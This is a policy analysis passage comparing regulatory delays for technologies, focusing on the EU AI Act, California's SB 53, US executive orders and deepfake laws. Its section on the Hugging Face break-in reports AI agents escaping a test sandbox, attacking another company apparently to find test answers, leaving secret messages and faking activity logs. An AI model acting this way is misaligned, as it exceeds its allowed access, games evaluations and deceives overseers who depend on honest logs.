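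The order in which the rules arrived also counts against the theory that law is slow mainly because technology surprises lawmakers. The Commission foresaw hiring software in its 2021 proposal, but the rules for it will apply more than six and a half years after that proposal. The rules for general-purpose models came first, even though the proposal did not anticipate ChatGPT. They were easier to put into practice because they concern fewer companies, have a single main enforcer and could rely on a code of practice instead of formal standards.

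### Data collected before the rules

Developers had gathered much of their training data years before August 2025. They copied text and pictures from billions of web pages, and some downloaded books from pirate libraries. EU copyright law allows companies to copy material for data mining if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not opted out. But few authors or publishers opted out before ChatGPT's release, because they did not know developers were using their work this way. OpenAI published instructions for blocking its web crawler only in August 2023.

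The AI Act's remedy is to require developers to disclose their data on a form that the Commission published in July 2025. According to PYMNTS, they must list the main datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of data taken. They can give dataset sizes in broad ranges. Open Future, a European digital policy group, had proposed a more detailed form and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission watered it down.

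Many developers have not published the required summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In a later check, the blogger Kieran Maynard found none on the official form from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. He attributes this to the extra time allowed for older models, but that cannot explain the missing summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out well after August 2025. Some of the companies that received requests from the AI Office in August 2026 had not published the form, so compliance may yet improve.

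For older models, the information may no longer exist. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers leave gaps in the summary if records are missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover, provided they explain why. They also don't require developers to retrain older models or remove material from what those models have learned where past actions cannot be undone. The late start did cause this gap. A simple duty introduced in 2021 to keep training data records would have cost little and would not have required anyone to foresee ChatGPT.

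Even a complete summary would only help authors and publishers make a claim. They would still have to prove that a developer used their work and infringed their rights, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes. A list of web domains shows which sites a developer used, but often not which articles or photographs.

Deleting a book from the training data does not remove what a model has already learned from it, because training adjusts billions of parameters slightly for each piece of text. The developer can filter the model's answers or train it further to avoid the book, but neither reliably removes every trace. Retraining without the book would work, but for a large model this can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators agreed that they could order a company to erase a model trained unlawfully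 on personal data, but they have not used that power against a major chatbot.

Settlements have involved more money. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. An American judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful but pirating them was not, so the payment was for how the company got the books.

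European courts may go further. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, a London court had ruled that an image model did not contain copies of the photographs used to train it. If the Munich view prevails, copyright owners could demand changes to existing models as well as payment. They can probably get only compensation for material that a model has learned from but cannot reproduce.

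## Frontier models in the United States

Congress has never passed a law on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. California's law on them began to apply on 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release and five months after the EU's duties for new models did. About six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and a state official said the incident fell below the law's threshold for reporting.

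### Pledges and an executive order

In July 2023 the White House obtained pledges from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, with some help from outsiders, and to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The pledges carried no penalties for companies that broke them.

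President Biden went further that October with Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

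California's law is a better end point for the rule delay than the 2023 order. The order came only 11 months after ChatGPT and could count as a specific binding rule, since the Act behind it carries penalties. But it lasted less than 15 months and never produced a regular reporting duty.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier bills. OpenAI opposed the first, SB 1047, as did eight of California's members of Congress, who called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed Wiener's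 narrower bill, SB 53.

The table compares the two with New York's RAISE Act. The details of SB 53 come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (January 2026) | RAISE Act (January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
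| Main duties | Follow a written safety plan, be able to shut models down, and hold back any that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
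| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that was too dangerous. SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer but requires it to publish a framework explaining how it decides, how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds and how it secures its model weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it sets no particular standard for managing that risk, as an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee points out, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it.

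SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and no frontier developer may punish those staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

SB 53's penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The law sets no fine for smaller developers, although they too must report incidents and publish some information about new models.

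Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, the law he signed, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. His veto led to lighter duties and delayed them. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That seems roughly right for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026 and which no state will require until Illinois does in 2028.

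### New York, Illinois and the federal override

New York's law covers much the same companies as California's but gives them less time to report an incident. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own framework, which outsiders otherwise have to take largely on trust.

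Federal politicians have tried to stop states from making such rules. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

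Developers have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since several states could soon ask them for overlapping reports on the same event. SB 53, which is weaker than the vetoed SB 1047, partly addresses this by letting California designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own. A company that meets that standard then satisfies California too. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he had no regrets because the better way to regulate AI was at the federal level. Two years after the veto, Congress had not passed a law to do so.

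### Early access and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The Trump administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners that the government helps choose.

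The arrangement is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, wherever they were. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity work. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Some users regained access to Mythos 5 on 27 June. The government lifted the controls three days later, after talks about limiting misuse, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, MeriTalk reports. The public had been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

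The legal basis was weak, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce used a procedure that lets it confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. It cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. It also had to treat answering a user's question as an export, even though users never receive the model's weights or code and the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But software can be reverse-engineered too, and the rules do not treat giving the finished version of a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. One company sued on 23 June.

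No state's frontier law could have removed a model so quickly. SB 53 only allows the attorney general to seek fines in court. The removal came with little explanation, though, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes officials for having no formal testing process or agreed threshold for deciding when a model was too dangerous.

### Whether the United States now licenses models

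Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. It got the go-ahead for a broad launch around 8 July. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee takes this to show that Anthropic was not a special case.

Adam Conner makes the fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps give the president control over which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. In his view, a company that has watched Anthropic lose its best products will hardly feel free to refuse a request from the administration. Conner accepts that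 the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that an administration with a record of punishing its opponents could use the same power to favour a friendly company without having to explain itself.

The framework's secrecy makes this harder to rule out. According to an Axios report quoted by Techdirt, the administration finished the framework in early August and briefed the leading companies at the White House, but did not plan to publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, that it is still unclear which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

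The administration is right about the law and can point to the order's own disclaimer. Just Security notes that the president could not have created a compulsory permit without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to do so. OpenAI also agreed to its delay. Commerce acted against Anthropic after release and over a reported flaw in its safeguards, so the case does not show that the government punishes companies for skipping the review.

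Even so, "licensing" fairly describes June and early July, when one company needed a licence by law and another waited for approval it did not legally need. It is less clear that this is a lasting system. A company could test it by releasing a powerful model over the government's objection, but there were no reports of that by early December. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A licensing system with that exemption would miss China's best models.

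None of this ends the rule delay. The framework is unpublished and has no penalties of its own, and the export controls used against Anthropic are general law. China's regulator also turned a filing requirement into something close to a licence for chatbots, but it published the regulation first.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of major AI companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the federal approach they endorsed as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

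The accord has had deadlines since 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards.

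These commitments are more specific than the pledges of 2023, and the audits would come a year earlier than those in Illinois. But they are voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no fine under the accord. A broken promise can still have legal consequences if a state treats it as deceiving the public, which is part of California's case against OpenAI.

### What the law required after the Hugging Face break-in

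In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 and a more powerful unreleased model got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets.

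Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. The government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch less than two weeks before that. Its review concerned what customers could do with the model and had little bearing on what OpenAI did with it internally.

SB 53 was the only American law in force that specifically required frontier developers to report incidents. It requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

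- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

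Nobody was killed or hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth could apply. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would deceive the company and escape. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties.

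California's government agreed that OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke, although OpenAI could still dispute that catastrophic risk increased.

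Arnold and Llerena identify a basic flaw in this design. Officials need details to judge whether a model was deceptive and whether the danger had grown, but a company has to report those details only if both are true. Even a required report needs little more than the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

Other laws would have added little. New York's and Illinois' were not yet in force, and they define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's. The June executive order did not require incident reports. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may have applied, but the Commission could not enforce it until August. Federal law makes hacking a crime, but it is aimed at people who break in intentionally, and nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. California requires companies to disclose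 some thefts of personal data, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, but the bill's wording supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own without a user's request, or if important controls failed, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have contested whether the risk had demonstrably increased, but arguing that its agents were persistent rather than deceptive would not have exempted it from reporting.

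### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company.

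The suit relies on two general laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety. The second is public nuisance law, which a New Mexico judge had used against Meta in August. The known damage from the attack fell mainly on one company, so California will have to show that OpenAI's testing endangered the wider public.

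General law has a practical advantage over SB 53, which provides only fines, because it lets the state ask for court orders to change how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged violations. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is just $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalty would be about $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted every misled customer.

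OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own break-ins within weeks. These disclosures support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common, but they do not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

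### Whether the transparency laws changed anything

The public account of the break-in came from the companies involved and outside investigators, not from SB 53. Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI chose to explain its part, and METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them in. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. A company that decides what to disclose can leave out the most embarrassing facts. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents took over a German website.

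SB 53 may have had more effect on whether companies keep their own promises. Leading developers already published safety frameworks, but since January 2026 a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In August OpenAI paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, after finding that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own (Fortune (2026)). SB 53 gave the company a legal reason to follow its framework, but the bad publicity from July could explain the pause just as well.

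The public would not see some effects of SB 53, because incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the state will not publish its first anonymised overview of incidents until 2027. Legislators do not seem to know much more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". As of early December there were no reports of a fine, so the enforcement delay stood at 11 months.

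The incident has changed the politics of AI regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom signed bills that set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, WilmerHale reports.

The reporting gap came from SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, which California lawmakers adopted after the veto of a broader bill, and not from legislating too late. The law had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it already covered unreleased models. Newsom's office says the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but its annual review only requires officials to consider which models and developers it should cover, not which incidents developers must report.

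## How the delays compare and which gaps outlasted the rules

Illinois and China each had a rule in place by the time a technology reached the public, while California's feed law came about 15 years after ranked feeds did. The table covers all the cases and adds South Korea and Japan, which have passed general AI laws. Delays of four years or more are rounded to the nearest half year, and "so far" means up to early December 2026.

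| Technology | Jurisdiction | Mass deployment | First specific rule applied | Rule delay | Enforcement delay | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police live facial recognition | England and Wales | Early 2024 | None | Nearly 3 years so far | None to measure | When scanning is justified |
| Face recognition by immigration officers | US (federal) | Spring 2025 | None | Over 1.5 years so far | None to measure | Agencies can drop their own policies |
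| Photo tagging | Illinois | 2011 | October 2008 | None | Over 13 years, for Facebook | Public bodies are exempt |
| Scraped face databases | EU | January 2020 | February 2025 | 5 years | 22 months so far | Clearview keeps the faces |
| Face recognition | China | 2017 to early 2020 | June 2025 | 5 to 8 years | Unclear | Police use |
| Recommender algorithms | EU | October 2009 | August 2023 | 14 years | About 2 years | Ranking by engagement |
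| Recommender algorithms | California | October 2009 | January 2025 | 15 years | No sanction reported | Adults, and pending lawsuits |
| Recommender algorithms | China | 2016 | March 2022 | 5 to 6 years | Unclear | Vague duties |
| Sharing sexual deepfakes | Virginia | December 2017 | July 2019 | 1.5 years | Not known | Anonymous accounts abroad |
| Sharing sexual deepfakes | England and Wales | December 2017 | January 2024 | 6 years | Not known | Anonymous accounts abroad |
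| Platforms hosting sexual deepfakes | US (federal) | December 2017 | May 2026 | 8.5 years | Over 6 months so far | Copies that nobody reports |
| Nudification tools | EU | December 2017 | December 2026 | 9 years | Days so far | Foreign sites, downloaded models |
| Election deepfakes | Texas | December 2017 | September 2019 | Under 2 years | Not known | Courts have blocked similar laws |
| Deepfakes | China | August 2019 | January 2023 | 3.5 years | Unclear | Tools that add no label |
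| Labels on AI images | EU and California | 2022 | August 2026 | 4 years | 4 months so far | Tools that add no label |
| Public chatbots | China | Late August 2023 | August 2023 | None | Unclear | Systems not offered to the public |
| Companion chatbots | China | 2023 | July 2026 | About 3 years | Unclear | Children who evade age checks |
| General-purpose models | EU | November 2022 | August 2025 | 32 months | 16 months so far | Older models, until August 2027 |
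| Frontier models | California | November 2022 | January 2026 | 37 months | 11 months so far | Many incidents during testing |
| Generative, high-impact and frontier AI | South Korea | November 2022 | January 2026 | Nearly 38 months | Most fines deferred | How to apply the law |
| AI in general | Japan | November 2022 | None | 4 years so far | None to measure | No penalties |

These 21 rows provide less evidence than 21 independent cases would, because four involve the EU's AI Act and four start with the release of ChatGPT.

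### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The ruling and opposition parties had agreed on it before parliament approved it in December 2024, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that officials called the act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That overstates how new they were, because the EU's duties for the most powerful models had already applied for more than five months and California's for three weeks.

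South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label realistic fakes. Companies running high-impact systems need risk plans and human oversight. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three criteria for the frontier duties: training with more than 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. The science ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Companies had about 13 months to prepare before this grace period, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* still finds numerous problems in putting the law into practice.

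Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, taking less time after ChatGPT's release than California took to pass SB 53. The law asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate misuse and offer guidance, but it has no fines, so it does not end the rule delay.

Binding duties took effect in the EU, California and South Korea between 32 and 38 months after ChatGPT's release. The EU amended a proposal already under negotiation, California legislated after a veto, and South Korea's rival parties reached an agreement. Public attention to ChatGPT may have affected the timing more than the law-making procedure did, although each place could also see what the others were drafting.

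### Delays with earlier technologies

There is little research on how long laws usually take to follow a technology. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes from 2013 with readers' comments, found that almost all the studies covered industries that were already heavily regulated, so it estimates some delays from individual histories. American phone hackers were active by the mid-1960s, but Congress passed its main computer crime laws only in the mid-1980s. One reader adds aviation, where 23 years passed between the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 and the American Air Commerce Act of 1926. In Britain the delay was 17 years.

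Those aviation delays are measured from the invention. Regular passenger flights in Britain began in 1919, so measuring from mass deployment instead would cut the British delay from 17 years to about one.

In *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, Kolacz and Quintavalla compare how law responded to new forms of money, windmills and data storage over several centuries, and conclude that it usually follows widespread use, not invention. In 1444, for example, a Dutch water authority ordered drainage mills to run whenever there was enough wind. As mills multiplied, they pumped so much water into the shared storage basin that it threatened nearby farms. The authorities enlarged the sluices, began requiring permits and in 1562 fixed the basin's water level.

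Their conclusion fits most of the table, but their method partly guarantees it. They chose three technologies and excluded laws passed out of fear before a technology spread. They also mention early attempts to regulate self-driving cars, which don't fit their conclusion, and say they don't offer a definitive answer.

A statistical model can also forecast federal action from the dates on which American states adopt a policy. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) tested such a model on past policies, including controls on ingredients for methamphetamine. For those controls, the first five states' dates gave a better forecast than the first ten. Nine states had legalised recreational marijuana by July 2018, and the model put the probability of federal legalisation in 2021 at about 9.7%, among the highest for any year. The federal government did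 not legalise it that year. A forecast spread over so many years is hard to prove wrong, but it is little help in predicting when Congress might follow the 30 or more states with laws on political deepfakes.

### Why some rules came sooner

Victims the public can easily picture seem to speed up a response. Virginia took no more than 18 months to penalize sharing sexual deepfakes, whereas the harm from feeds is spread across millions of people and is hard to trace to any one post. Finance had an even faster response. High-speed computer trading played a part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged for a few minutes. According to the 2013 notes, the Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for pausing trades five weeks later, although high-speed trading had been growing dramatically since 2005.

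But a scandal is neither sufficient nor necessary for quick regulation. DeepNude's victims in 2019 were as easy to picture as Grok's, yet the EU did not ban such tools for another seven years. Illinois legislated in 2008, while companies were still testing finger scans in shops. Victims may also be hidden because nobody collects the data. Liu calls the time before a technology's effects become reliably visible the "observational lag". He notes that regulators can respond quickly to what they see while missing most of what companies have deployed.

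The flash crash rules and China's chatbot rules show that an agency can write a rule quickly. But China's delays look shorter partly because they start later. Toutiao became China's leading news app about seven years after Facebook made its ranked feed the default. China's delay for feeds is eight or nine years shorter than the EU's, but its rules took effect only about a year and a half earlier. China's face recognition rules came four months after the EU's ban on scraping. Virginia's legislature dealt with sexual deepfakes years before China's full deepfake regulation.

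The First Amendment explains more about whether American rules survive than about how fast they arrive. Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, well before most places, and a court struck down California's newer law years later. The First Amendment also can't explain why the EU took 14 years to regulate feeds.

The most consistent pattern is that governments are slow to restrict technology they use themselves. Both face recognition cases without a specific rule involve government users. China's 2025 rules leave the police wide discretion, and the Illinois Act exempts public bodies. In 2026 Colorado legislators shelved three bills that would have restricted police access to potentially identifying data, including location records from number plate readers, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*.

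The EU is the main exception. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public except for certain purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. The ban may have been easier for the EU to propose because it does not run local police forces. National governments, which do run them, insisted on the exceptions.

Existing general law might also reduce the pressure for new rules, though it does not seem to be the main cause of the delays. British ministers could point to data protection and human rights law for years, and the EU already had the GDPR when Clearview became known. But the United States did not regulate feeds sooner than Europe, even though Section 230 had weakened the general law there. An existing law can even speed up regulation if legislators only have to amend it, as Virginia's did.

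Companies have opposed many of these rules, and George Stigler's theory, as summarised by Carvão and colleagues, may explain why they often succeed. It holds that an industry has more reason to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* similarly criticises vested interests that expect short-term costs from precaution. The theory fits feeds, where large companies lobbied and sued, and the sharing of sexual deepfakes, which had no respectable defenders. It fits nudifiers badly, since their makers also had little political influence but still avoided an EU ban for nine years. Industries can also want rules, as when American aviation leaders asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because they thought the public would not trust flying without it.

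Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, put more weight on ignorance, arguing that regulators know less than developers and that an AI system's risks change with its use. They overstate ChatGPT's role in the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed 19 months before ChatGPT's release, though ChatGPT did change the Act. The Commission did foresee the need for rules on hiring software, but those rules still do not apply. This delay is closer to what the European Environment Agency found in its histories of health and environmental hazards, *Science for precautionary decision-making*, where a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

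These comparisons cannot establish a cause. If each of the seven explanations is either present or absent in a case, there are 128 possible combinations and only 21 rows, many of them related. Changing one deployment date can also change a delay by years. One clear exception is enough to show that an explanation is incomplete, but the cases cannot rank the explanations reliably. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* likewise concludes that nobody knows what drives new AI rules, and offers only an educated guess that technical breakthroughs and public attention work together.

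### Things that cannot be undone

Some gaps remain because nobody can undo what happened before the rule. These include deepfakes that people have already copied, the weights of early image generators, and missing records of what developers used to train their models.

Data or a model is much harder to withdraw once many people hold copies. Facebook could delete more than a billion faceprints because it controlled them all. Stability AI could not delete every copy of Stable Diffusion, because thousands of people had downloaded it. An early rule is therefore most valuable just before a company publishes its data or model, and less urgent while the company holds the only copy.

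Even then, the rule has to reach the person who would do the copying. Large developers would probably have obeyed a duty to keep training records because they wanted to do business in Europe, but someone publishing an unfiltered image model outside Europe could have ignored a limit.

### Entrenched uses

Ranking by predicted engagement is the use most likely to have become entrenched. Platforms have built their advertising businesses on it, and users have grown accustomed to it. Regulators writing a rule in 2009 would have faced a much smaller industry.

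It might not have been a good rule, though, because in 2009 nobody had good evidence on which kind of ranking was harmful. Entrenched practices can also be changed, though with difficulty. The Dutch authorities had too many windmills for decades and still brought the water level under control. The Commission's case against TikTok should provide better evidence of how hard such change is, because the Commission wants a large platform to rely less on viewing time. If TikTok can do so without losing much business, lawmakers will have overestimated how entrenched this kind of ranking was.

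Police facial recognition in Britain fits better under political choice, since the government wants more of it.

### Unenforced rules

Introducing unenforced rules earlier would usually have changed little, because Clearview, or an undressing site with anonymous owners, can ignore a ban no matter when it took effect.

Several of the longer waits are partly deliberate. The EU gave itself no power to fine model developers during the first 12 months, and South Korea is deferring most fines. This is reasonable while companies are still learning what a new law requires, but it makes the date a rule starts to apply a poor guide to when anyone will enforce it.

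Illinois residents did not have to wait for a regulator, but getting Facebook to pay still took more than 13 years. For most of the first three years, Facebook had not yet launched the feature widely, and litigation took up most of the rest. A long enforcement delay can therefore come from slow courts, a slow regulator or a period when nobody had yet broken the rule.

### People and uses left out

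Legislators create many gaps on purpose. Illinois exempted public bodies in 2008, when face recognition was rare, so the exemption was not a result of regulating late. California's lawmakers chose to protect only minors in the state's feed law and to keep SB 53's reporting duty narrow.

Exemptions for systems already in use, such as the EU's for older AI models and hiring tools, are different because they exist only where systems were deployed before the rules applied. Deploying first did cause this gap, although legislators could still have set a shorter transitional period or a final compliance date for every system.

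### Early rules that missed or slipped

Acting early does not guarantee a rule that works. Neither the EU's 2021 proposal nor China's deepfake regulation was adequate for ChatGPT. Lawmakers in both places soon filled the gap, but Colorado's experience was worse.

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. It covered high-risk systems used in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take care to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' impact and manage the risks. Governor Jared Polis signed it but objected to its "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect.

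Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to move the date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). xAI then sued, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. The court's order also covered any replacement passed that session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

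Colorado legislators introduced the replacement for the 2024 law on 1 May 2026, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The Senate approved the final text by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 11 months after the original start date, so the 2024 duties never applied.

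The replacement covers much the same decisions but requires less of companies. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes. Companies must instead tell people that they use such a system. If someone is turned down, the company must explain within 30 days what role the system played. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

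The difference matters most for discrimination that people cannot detect from their own cases. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60% of applicants over 50 and 40% of equally qualified younger ones. An impact assessment could reveal the pattern before anyone was rejected. Under the new law, a rejected 55-year-old receives an explanation of their own rejection, which may look sensible. General discrimination law still applies, but the applicant would need to suspect a pattern to use it.

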